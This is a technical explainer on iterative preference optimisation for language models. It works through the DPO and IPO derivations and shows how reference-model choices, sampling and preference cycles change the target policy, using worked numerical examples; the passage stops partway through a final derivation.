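# Iterative preference optimisation and the choice of training objective

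## Preference optimisation in one round and in many

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Developers first train a model to predict text and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model can then write many different responses to the same prompt, some much better than others. Preference optimisation shifts it towards the better ones, using pairs of responses in which a person or an automated system has marked one as better. This is practical because most people can pick the better of two summaries more easily than they can write a good one. Developers can train the model once, on an existing dataset, or in rounds, with the latest model writing new responses for comparison.

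The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability that it writes response y to prompt x. The base model, π₀, is the model before any preference training.

### Preference pairs and the score behind them

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected by a labeller. The labeller may be a person, a program that checks answers, the model itself, or a reward model, which is a separate network that gives each response a numerical score. The pair records which response was preferred but not by how much, so turning pairs into an objective that a policy can maximise requires an assumption about how the labeller chooses.

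The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952. Each response has a single score r(x, y), and the score difference fixes the chance that the labeller prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The assumption is strong because it rules out cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. A group of people with different tastes can easily produce such cycles.

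Before 2023 the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to the pairs, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to maximise

average r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a policy and a reference model, it is the average of log(p/q) over the policy's responses, where p is a response's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives equal probability to eight responses and the policy always produces the same one of them, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1.

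A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy could move towards bad text that scores highly. The penalty also preserves variety, because maximising reward alone would lead the policy to produce a single high-scoring answer. A larger weight β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the inverse η = 1/β measures the strength of the update.

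### How DPO turns the objective into a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the second stage is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their argument has four steps.

First comes the best possible policy. Writing the KL term out as an average, the objective for one prompt is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. The score can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π₀ by exp(r/β). That product does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

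π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is the target policy, π = π⋆. This policy is the base model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. When two responses differ by one point in score, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by 2.7 if β = 1, and by about 22,000 if β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

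This formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The second step is to solve it for the score instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy can be used to score responses. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

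The third step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two scores. The term β log Z(x), which contains the intractable sum, is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels.

What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. With c for the chosen response and d for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is

−log σ( β log[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − β log[π(d|x)/π₀(d|x)] )

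and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression, with the difference in implicit reward as the predictor. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that nothing gets lost on the way, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability: every set of scores, up to a constant per prompt, corresponds to the implicit reward of some policy.

Suppose the base model gives the chosen response a log probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, so it favours the rejected response. Before the first update π equals π₀, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the policy's log probabilities are −40 and −43. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, a difference of 5. With β = 0.1 the implicit rewards differ by 0.5, so the policy now gives this choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the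 loss is 0.474. With β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log probabilities give a loss of 0.079.

The next update is also smaller. The gradient raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. In the example with β = 0.1, that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

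A weakness of this loss is that it can stay the same while both responses become less probable, because it depends only on the difference between their log ratios. In the example, if both of the trained log probabilities fall by 10, to −50 and −53, the difference in log ratios is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474, but the chosen response is about 22,000 times less probable. For this reason some developers add an NLL term, a second loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

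The derivation shows that minimising the loss gives π⋆ if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs are unlimited and cover the possible responses, and the policy is flexible enough. Real training stops well short of that minimum, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the DPO loss raises expected reward.

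### From one dataset to several rounds

The derivation does not require the responses to come from any particular source. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes them, but their own experiments did not all follow this. For film reviews, they had a fine-tuned model write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six pairs from each set. For summaries, they reused human comparisons of text from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, the responses came from an unidentified large model, so they had to build a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to narrow the mismatch with the model that wrote them.

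All three cases are one-shot DPO, in which the preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. By the end of training, the policy may write responses quite unlike any in the dataset, with no labels to judge them by. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could make use of unlabelled prompts by labelling its own responses.

Earlier work with explicit reward models, including Llama 2, had already alternated between sampling and training, as *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) points out. For DPO, *Iterative reasoning preference optimization*, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, traces the practice to *Some things are more Cringe than others*, by Xu, Lee and colleagues, a December 2023 paper about a different loss. In the first version of that paper, iterative DPO was little more than a row in a table of results, included for comparison with the paper's pairwise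 cringe loss. Only a later revision put "iterative preference optimization" in the title. The recipe had two rounds. The first trained on 10,000 human comparisons, and the second added new pairs, made by sampling four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts and using a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Snorkel AI, a data company, then released a model built with three rounds of DPO. Its model card dates from January 2024, though later papers often date the model to 2023. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, Snorkel sampled five responses per prompt, ranked them with a small public model called PairRM, trained on the top and bottom ones, and used the result as the base for the next round. That same month, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which the model being trained also labels the data.

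### The loop and its choices

Stripped of the particulars, the procedure looks like this:

1. Take a base model π₀, a set of prompts and a labeller. Set both the current policy and the reference model to π₀.
2. For each prompt, sample K responses from the current policy.
3. Let the labeller score or compare them, and form a preference pair, usually from the best and the worst.
4. Minimise the DPO loss on the pairs. The trained model becomes the current policy.
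5. Decide whether to replace the reference model or the labeller, and return to step 2 until T rounds are complete.

Published versions of "iterative DPO" differ at nearly every line, and papers do not always mention how.

Most versions sample the compared responses from the current policy, which makes the data on-policy. *LegalDrill* (2026) also allows a stronger teacher model to help generate the pairs, and *PILAF* (2025) interpolates between the current policy and the reference model, which reduces to plain sampling in the first round, when the two are identical. Versions also differ in how they choose pairs from the samples. For mathematics problems with known answers, Lanchantin and colleagues draw one correct and one incorrect response at random, and skip any prompt on which the model got everything right or everything wrong. Pairing the best response with the worst gives the clearest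 contrast, but *Just Say What You Want* (2024) deliberately narrows the gap in later rounds, on the view that a policy gains nothing from more of the easy distinctions it has already learned. Pairs become harder to label as the gap closes. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, found that two responses from the same model are far more alike than two from an existing dataset, and expect a reward model to rank them less accurately.

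The labeller is usually a reward model, for reasons of cost. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) obtains its reward model once, before the first round, and applies it to eight new responses per prompt in every round. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy could replace the separate reward model, but this seems a worse choice, because *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that separately fitted preference models classify newly generated responses more accurately than implicit ones do. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) scores responses one at a time because the work then grows in proportion to their number, whereas ranking a long list with a model that compares two at a time takes much more work.

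Two further choices, the reference model and the starting weights, are easily confused. The loss penalises departure from the reference model. *LegalDrill* keeps this model fixed. *Just Say What You Want* replaces it each round with the model from the end of the previous round, so the penalty restarts from zero and the target shifts. The starting weights are where the optimiser begins. Xu and colleagues started both rounds from the same fine-tuned model, while Snorkel continued from the latest one. The worked example shows how the two choices interact. A round that starts from its own reference model begins with a loss of 0.693 on every pair, as in the first round. If the weights carry over but the reference stays at π₀, the round begins with the log ratios built up in earlier rounds.

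Each round of training can reuse preference pairs from earlier rounds or discard them. In *RLHF Workflow* the dataset starts empty and grows with each round, and Xu and colleagues mixed their original human comparisons with the new ones. *LegalDrill* trains each round only on that round's pairs. Keeping old pairs gives more data for the same labelling cost, but some of that data comes from earlier versions of the policy.

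### How often the generator catches up

The remaining choice is the synchronisation interval, s, which is the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues treat one-shot DPO and fully online training as the two extremes of this interval.

| Regime | Interval s | Where the responses come from |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot (offline) DPO | infinite | A dataset fixed before training |
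| Iterative DPO | One pass through a round's dataset | The policy at the end of the previous round |
| Semi-online DPO | A handful of steps to about a hundred | A recent copy of the policy |
| Fully online DPO | 1 | The current policy |

The names of these methods overlap. Shen and colleagues call their method iterative and train on 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, or 78 steps between updates of the generator. Lanchantin and colleagues call a run with s = 100 semi-online. On their instruction-following task, however, a full pass through the 1,000 prompts takes only 32 steps, so their intervals of 5 and 10 steps update the generator several times per pass. Batch sizes differ between the two papers, so the step counts are not strictly comparable, but the interval is still more informative than the method's name.

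Computation and waiting time both favour longer intervals. Every round requires sampling and labelling, which one-shot DPO does at most once. At s = 1 the trainer also has to wait for responses from the latest weights, whereas with a longer interval many machines can generate the responses for all of that interval's prompts in parallel. DPO can train on these older responses because its loss does not depend on how they were generated. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate the gradient from the current policy's own samples, so they need a correction when those samples are out of date.

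### Data, reference model, labeller

Three things in the loss can therefore change between rounds: the data, the reference model and the labeller. One-shot DPO keeps all three fixed, while self-rewarding training can change them all at once. Other methods fall between these two. sDPO, which Shen and colleagues list among the iterative methods, divides an existing preference dataset into parts and trains on them in turn. It uses no fresh responses, so any benefit from the repetition must come from something else. In Xu and colleagues' two rounds, the responses changed, but so did the labeller, from people to a reward model.

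This makes it hard to say why repetition helps when it does. Shen and colleagues got better results by training over more rounds with less data in each, holding the total constant. They suggest that the improvement comes from updating both the generator and the reference model. That may well be right, but their procedure updates the two together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Shortening the synchronisation interval creates the same problem whenever the reference model follows the generator, as it does in some of Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, because the data become fresher and the penalty resets more often at the same time.

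## What the target becomes when preferences follow a single score

Training runs usually introduce fresh responses and a new reference model together, but their effects on the target policy can be derived separately. If the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model and every round reaches its target policy exactly, fresh responses do not change the target, but each new reference model does.

### A fixed reference gives every round the same target

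Take two responses, i and j. The labeller prefers i with probability P = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). Let d be the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for the two. The average DPO loss on this pair is

−P · log σ(d) − (1 − P) · log σ(−d)

which is smallest when σ(d) = P, and therefore when d = rᵢ − rⱼ. A policy whose implicit reward equals the score, up to a constant, meets this condition for every pair at once. The sampler determines how often each pair appears, and so how much it weighs in the total loss. Changing the weights in a sum does not move its minimum if one policy already minimises every term.

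Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the DPO loss has a single optimum when the sampler has full support, meaning it gives every response nonzero probability. They also proved that this optimum is the same for all such samplers if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Full support matters because the labels don't constrain a response that never appears in a comparison.

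Iterative DPO with the reference fixed at π₀ therefore has the target π₀ · exp(r/β), suitably normalised, in every round. The starting weights do not change this target, since they affect only how training reaches the optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0, 1 and 2, and that β = 1. Multiplying each base probability by the exponential of its score gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives a target of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If the base model writes both responses in each pair independently, only 18% of pairs compare C with something else. If the trained policy writes them, 45% do. The labeller still prefers C to B in 73% of comparisons, so the target is unchanged, but the second round provides far more evidence about how much to raise C's probability. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence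 of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) bases its proof of faster convergence on this effect.

The result also holds only if the labels are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model implies. If the reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, P equals 1 however small the difference in scores. The loss then keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimises it. Exact training on such labels would put all the probability on C in the first round, even with a fixed reference. Many published loops label this way, including those that pair the best and worst of several samples. Preference distillation, which Kim and colleagues adapt to repeated rounds, avoids the problem by weighting each order of the pair in the loss by its probability under the reward model, σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) for i over j.

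### A moving reference compounds the update

Now replace the reference after each round with the policy that the round produced, as *Just Say What You Want* does. The normalising constants are the same for every response to a prompt, so they can be left out:

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

π_K ∝ π₀ · exp(K·r/β)

K exact rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/K. In the example, the policy changes as follows.

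| Rounds | A | B | C | Average score | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at the values for one round.

Replacing the reference after each round means that training counts the same preference again. After an exact first round, C's implicit reward is one point higher than B's. This matches the labeller's 73% preference for C, so more training against π₀ would change nothing. Replacing the reference resets the difference to zero, but the labeller still prefers C 73% of the time, so fitting the labels adds another full point. After five rounds, the difference measured against the original base model would be five points, which corresponds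 to a labeller who prefers C to B 99% of the time.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because in each round it applies only to divergence from the latest reference. Over five rounds those divergences add up to 0.70, while the final policy's divergence from the base model is 2.18. A developer who monitored only the divergence within each round would see it fall from 0.30 to 0.01 and might conclude that training had stabilised.

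Weak preferences also compound over rounds. If the scores were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and β were 0.1, the probabilities in the table would be the same. The labeller would prefer C to B only 52.5% of the time, yet C would still have probability 0.98 after five rounds.

As K grows, the policy approaches the one that maximises expected score with no penalty. According to a theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), that policy gives probability 1 to the top-scoring response and ignores minority preferences. But if several responses tie for the top score, they keep their relative probabilities from the base model, because every round multiplies them by the same factor. If a checker scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, the limit is the base model restricted to its correct answers, which keep whatever variety they had.

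The scores can differ between rounds. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the final policy is proportional to π₀ · exp((r₁ + … + r_K)/β). A mistake in one round's scores stays in that sum at a constant size, whereas with a fixed reference each round's target depends only on the current scores. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises the concern that noisy preferences bias the next reference model and that the errors may grow from round to round. In the exact formula, a mistake grows if later rounds repeat it, which they will if the same flawed reward model labels all of them. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel, so after K rounds their sum is typically about √K times the size of one mistake, while the true score has been counted K times.

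### A reference between the base model and the current policy

Developers can also mix the two references. Chen and colleagues analyse a geometric mix, in which the reference for round t + 1 is proportional to π_t^α · π₀^(1−α). The mix reduces to the fixed reference π₀ when α = 0 and to the moving reference π_t when α = 1.

Write the policy after t rounds as π₀ · exp(c_t · r/β), so that c_t counts how many single rounds' worth of update it contains. The next exact round keeps a share α of this and adds one more:

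c_{t+1} = α · c_t + 1

If c starts at zero, then c_K = 1 + α + … + α^(K−1) = (1 − α^K)/(1 − α), which approaches 1/(1 − α). The policy therefore converges to π₀ · exp(r/[β(1 − α)]), which is the target of a single round with β(1 − α) in place of β. With α = 0.5, c_t goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, and the probabilities in the example settle at 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. With α = 0.8, the limit is 5, which puts 0.98 on C. Including a small share of the base model in the reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated.

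The limit takes this form because a penalty of weight β for leaving the mix equals, up to a constant, a penalty of weight αβ for leaving the current policy plus one of weight (1 − α)β for leaving the base model. When the policy stops changing, the first penalty is at its minimum of zero and has no influence. Only the second still constrains the policy, and its weight is zero when α = 1.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a squared-loss alternative to DPO. They assume that the responses can be ranked so that, for any three, the preference for the highest over the lowest is at least as strong as the preference for the highest over the middle or the middle over the lowest. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this assumption. For α below 1, the log ratios between neighbours in the ranking stay within a bound proportional to 1/(1 − α). At α =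 1, the policy collapses onto the top response. The researchers also iterated the exact IPO update, without training a language model, on 4,924 preference tables that satisfy the assumption, built from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. The entropy of the final policy fell sharply towards zero as α increased.

### Kim and colleagues' objection, and the case for compounding

Kim and colleagues consider the moving reference flawed. Their example is REBEL, a 2024 method from Gao and colleagues that fits the difference in implicit reward directly to the difference in a reward model's scores, with the previous policy as the reference. Kim and colleagues think that training should recover both the target policy π₀ · exp(r/β) and the labeller's choice probabilities, and that compounding loses both, so they also advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO.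 A rising average score can hide this loss, as it does in the table.

The simpler of their two remedies is to keep π₀ as the reference. The other is reward calibration, which keeps the moving reference but subtracts from each score an estimate of what the policy has already learned:

r_k(x, y) = r(x, y) − β_c · log[π_k(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here β_c is the calibration level. Substituting this score into the exact update gives

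π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−β_c/β) · π₀^(β_c/β) · exp(r/β)

This is the geometric mix again, with α = 1 − β_c/β. For a calibration level β_c between 0 and β, repeated rounds therefore converge to the target of a single round at β_c. Setting β_c = β recovers the fixed reference, as Kim and colleagues point out. They treat β_c as a setting to tune, partly for stability, but its value also determines the policy that training approaches.

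Gao and colleagues, by contrast, count REBEL's behaviour as success. They proved that its expected reward approaches the maximum, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If the aim is to maximise reward, compounding is progress, because the KL penalty is there only to keep each step small and not to determine where the steps should end.

Li, Yan and colleagues make a similar argument for the moving reference. They trained LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, on easy, medium and hard pairs in turn, and reset the reference after each stage. They argue that a fixed reference can make the later stages unstable by causing large penalties or vanishing gradients. A reset does restore weight to pairs that the policy already orders by a wide margin. When the same reward model labels every round, however, the restored weight mostly goes to preferences that the policy has already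 fitted. Their argument is stronger for their own procedure, because each stage has different pairs and the sum combines three sets of preferences.

Which side is right depends on how far developers can trust the score. If it records whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, more reward means more correct answers, and developers have little reason to preserve the base model's rate of error. But a score fitted to human comparisons summarises disagreement between people and contains its own errors, and enough rounds of optimisation turn a 52.5% preference into near-certainty. Kim and colleagues have the better argument in that case.

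A developer who wants more reward can get it without a moving reference, since one exact round at a smaller β has the same target. The advantage of a moving reference is that each round makes a small change and gathers its data from responses close to the next target, whereas a single large step may depend on responses that the base model rarely writes. Developers can also take small steps without a stronger overall update if they raise β in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, five exact rounds at β = 5 end at the same target as one exact round at β = 1.

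### The claim that repeated rounds contract to exp(r)

In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the same exact update, with the previous policy as the reference. They claim, contrary to compounding, that every round brings the policy closer to ρ, the distribution proportional to exp(r). In the example, ρ is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Their proof, in an appendix, rests on a correct identity:

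KL(ρ ‖ π_{k+1}) = KL(ρ ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) − Δ/β

where Δ is the average score under ρ minus the average score under π_{k+1}. If Δ is never negative, the distance to ρ falls in every round that changes the policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues justify this condition by stating that ρ maximises expected reward. It does not. The policy that maximises expected reward always writes C, while ρ maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

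In the example, ρ has an average score of 1.58, and the moving-reference policy's average score exceeds this in the second round. KL(ρ ‖ π_k) is 1.04 for the base model, 0.23 after one round and 0.003 after two, but then rises to 0.16, 0.49 and 0.88 in the next three rounds. Anyone who stopped after two rounds would wrongly think that the policy had converged to ρ.

Replacing ρ with the policy that always writes C makes the proposition correct. Δ is then never negative, the distance to that policy falls from 2.30 to 0.02 over five rounds, and the result agrees with compounding. The distribution ρ is the target of a different procedure, which uses a fixed reference, a base model that gives every response equal probability, and β = 1. In that case π₀ · exp(r/β) is ρ, and a single exact round reaches it.

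Contraction to a distribution with some variety requires a training signal that fades as the policy approaches it. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove such a result for SPIN, a self-play method that takes its chosen responses from a dataset of good answers and its rejected ones from the current policy. If π_D is the distribution behind the dataset, the exact SPIN update is

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−1/β) · π_D^(1/β)

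For β of at least 1, each round multiplies the distance KL(π_D ‖ π_k) by at most 1 − 1/β, so at β = 2 it at least halves. When the policy matches the dataset, nothing distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and the update stops. Reward calibration has the same structure, with π₀ · exp(r/β_c) in place of π_D and β_c/β in place of 1/β, so the same proof shows that it converges for β_c between 0 and β. Ordinary iterative DPO with a moving reference does not stop this way, because the labeller prefers C to B just as often however rarely the policy writes B.

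Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-play cannot improve a model without limit. This conclusion holds despite the error, because even a compounding policy cannot score higher than the best response that has nonzero probability under the base model. They also report that gains levelled off after the third of six rounds on Qwen3-4B, but that experiment used their own imitation method, with dataset answers as the chosen responses, so it does not test the claim about iterative DPO.

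### Rounds that stop short of the exact solution

In practice, developers make a few passes over a finite set of pairs at a low learning rate, and the policy is still some way from its target when the next round begins. Kim and colleagues report gains in the second and third rounds of on-policy DPO with a fixed target, as one would expect if the first round had fallen short.

Their REBEL run gives a stronger indication. They trained Llama 3 8B for five rounds, with a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² in the rest. The length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won against a baseline model, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues take the fall as confirmation of their argument about compounding, but the results don't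 seem to fit the exact formula. Under that formula, the first round would multiply the score in the exponent by 1,000,000, the second would add 10,000 to that multiplier and the last three would add a total of 300. The first round would therefore have collapsed the policy and later rounds would have changed almost nothing, yet the win rate rose by three points over the next two. The later fall is small and may have another cause, such as overfitting to the reward model.

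Incomplete rounds also make the two kinds of reference harder to tell apart. Suppose each round covers a fifth of the distance to its own target, measured in log odds, and the weights carry over between rounds. After three rounds, the total change is 0.6 of one exact round's update with a moving reference and 0.49 with a fixed one. After five, the figures are 1.0 and 0.67. The difference in targets is plain only after twenty rounds, when the figures are 4.0 and 0.99.

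## What the target becomes when preferences do not follow a single score

With a fixed reference, training on fresh responses does not change the DPO target, but only because the Bradley–Terry model gives every pair a consistent difference in score. Real labellers may be less consistent, because people have different tastes and one person may judge one pair by accuracy and the next by tone. If their preferences do not fit a single score, the target policy depends on the sampler, which changes in every round of on-policy training.

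Suppose that three responses have these chances of winning a comparison:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A narrowly beats both B and C, but B beats C almost every time. No set of scores can produce these win rates, because if A scores higher than B, A must also beat C more often than B does.

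### The IPO loss and its solution

IPO is easier to analyse here than DPO because its target has an explicit formula for any table of preferences. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2023. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the loss is

( log[π(c|x)/π_ref(c|x)] − log[π(d|x)/π_ref(d|x)] − η/2 )²

where π_ref is the reference model and η = 1/β, as before. Unlike the DPO loss, this one starts to rise once the gap between the two log ratios passes η/2. If the labeller prefers i to j with probability P_ij, some labels pull the gap towards η/2 and the others towards −η/2. The average loss on that pair is smallest at a gap of η(P_ij − ½), which is 0.05η for a 55% preference and η/2 for certainty. IPO therefore has a finite target even when a reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen.

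With three responses, the ideal gaps can conflict. In the example, A should lead B by 0.05η and B should lead C by 0.45η. A would then lead C by 0.50η, but the ideal gap for that pair is only 0.05η. Minimising the loss gives a least-squares compromise that weights each pair by how often the sampler produces it.

Let μ be the sampler, which draws both responses independently, and let θ_i be response i's log ratio divided by η. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each θ_i is zero, so

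Σ_j μ_j · [θ_i − θ_j − (P_ij − ½)] = 0

This makes θ_i equal to Σ_j μ_j P_ij plus a constant that is the same for every response. The sum, written (Pμ)_i, is response i's average chance of beating a response from the sampler. The target policy is therefore

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp(η · (Pμ)_i)

### Fresh data move the target

If the sampler produces A, B and C equally often, B has the highest average chance of winning, at 0.633 against 0.533 for A and 0.333 for C, because it beats C so often. If the sampler produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, A moves ahead, at 0.5275 against 0.5225 for B, even though the labeller's preferences are the same. A ranks first whenever C makes up less than a ninth of the samples.

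On-policy training can cross that threshold even when the reference model stays fixed. Suppose the base model gives the three responses equal probability, η is 10, and every round uses the base model as the reference but draws its pairs from the latest policy.

| Exact rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
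| 4 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

One-shot training on the base model's responses would stop after the first round, with B far ahead. That round makes C rare, so B gains little from beating C in the second round, and A overtakes B.

The same reversal happens with DPO. Chen and colleagues show that at the DPO optimum, the fitted scores must reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampler, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. Under the fitted model, a response with a higher score always has a higher average win rate, so DPO and IPO rank the responses in the same order when they use the same sampler and a reference that gives every response equal probability, though the gaps between responses differ. More data from the same sampler would not remove the dependence on the sampler, which comes from fitting a single score to preferences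 that do not follow one.

A is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in more than half of their comparisons. Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed sampler makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every possible table of preferences. For any one table that has a Condorcet winner, a suitable sampler exists. It mostly draws the winner, since every other response wins less than half of its comparisons with the winner. Choosing this sampler requires already knowing the winner, but they argue that a well-trained model tends towards such a sampler because it writes good responses more often. The example supports this argument, although the first round had to make C rare before A could rank first.

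For any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a clear ranking in which the choice of sampler can put the best response in any position except last. If preferences get stronger between responses further apart in the ranking (strong transitivity, the assumption behind their IPO result in the previous section), every sampler gives the right order. IPO's gaps still vary with the sampler, even when the labels follow a single score. For Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, the gap between the top two responses is 0.204η under uniform sampling and 0.231η if nearly every sample is the top response. Under DPO, it is η in both cases.

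### Preference cycles can keep the policy moving

The three-response example settles down because it contains a clear winner. To study cases without one, Chen and colleagues write repeated IPO as

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^α · π₀^(1−α) · exp(η · Pμ_t)

As before, α controls how far the reference follows the current policy. The sampler μ_t draws a share λ of its responses from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution.

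Their example is rock-paper-scissors, in which each response beats one of the others with probability ½ + a and loses to the third with the same probability. An even mixture of the three is a fixed point, since each response then wins half of its comparisons. But the researchers proved that a policy starting close to this mixture moves away and keeps oscillating if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

Each round multiplies a small departure from the even mixture by the square root of the left-hand side. With a = 0.3, a fixed reference (α = 0) and fully on-policy sampling (λ = 1), the left-hand side is 0.75 at η = 5, so departures shrink by 13% a round. At η = 10 it is 3, so they grow by 73% a round.

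Suppose that at η = 10 the first sampler writes rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. After five rounds, the policy writes paper about 85% of the time. Over the next three rounds it favours scissors, then rock, then paper again, each with about the same probability, because the exact update favours whatever beats the previous round's favourite. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have a policy that writes scissors 56% of the time, with no sign that this preference is temporary.

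DPO is less stable. The corresponding condition is α² + 16a²η²λ²/3 ≥ 1, so oscillation starts at a quarter of the update strength. The factor is four because, near an even split, a small change in win probability changes the fitted Bradley–Terry score by about four times as much. In the example, the threshold for η falls from 5.8 to 1.4. At the default β = 0.1, exact DPO rounds with a fixed reference and fully on-policy data would oscillate on a cycle of 55% preferences.

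Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees IPO will converge from any starting policy:

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

Here ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of preference margins can stretch a vector. It is 0.52 for the rock-paper-scissors example, so with α = 0 and λ = 1 the guarantee covers η up to 3.8. The general bound tightens as the number of responses grows, and with four responses it allows only η below 1.33. The DPO version is too strict to be useful. With four responses, a uniform fixed sampler, half the data on-policy and a fixed reference, it requires η below 0.008, or β above 128.

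### Small steps towards the same fixed point

The researchers recommend a smaller α for stability, which is right if η stays constant. But, as with a single score, the target depends on α and η together. With fully on-policy data, a fixed point must satisfy

π ∝ π₀ · exp( [η/(1−α)] · Pπ )

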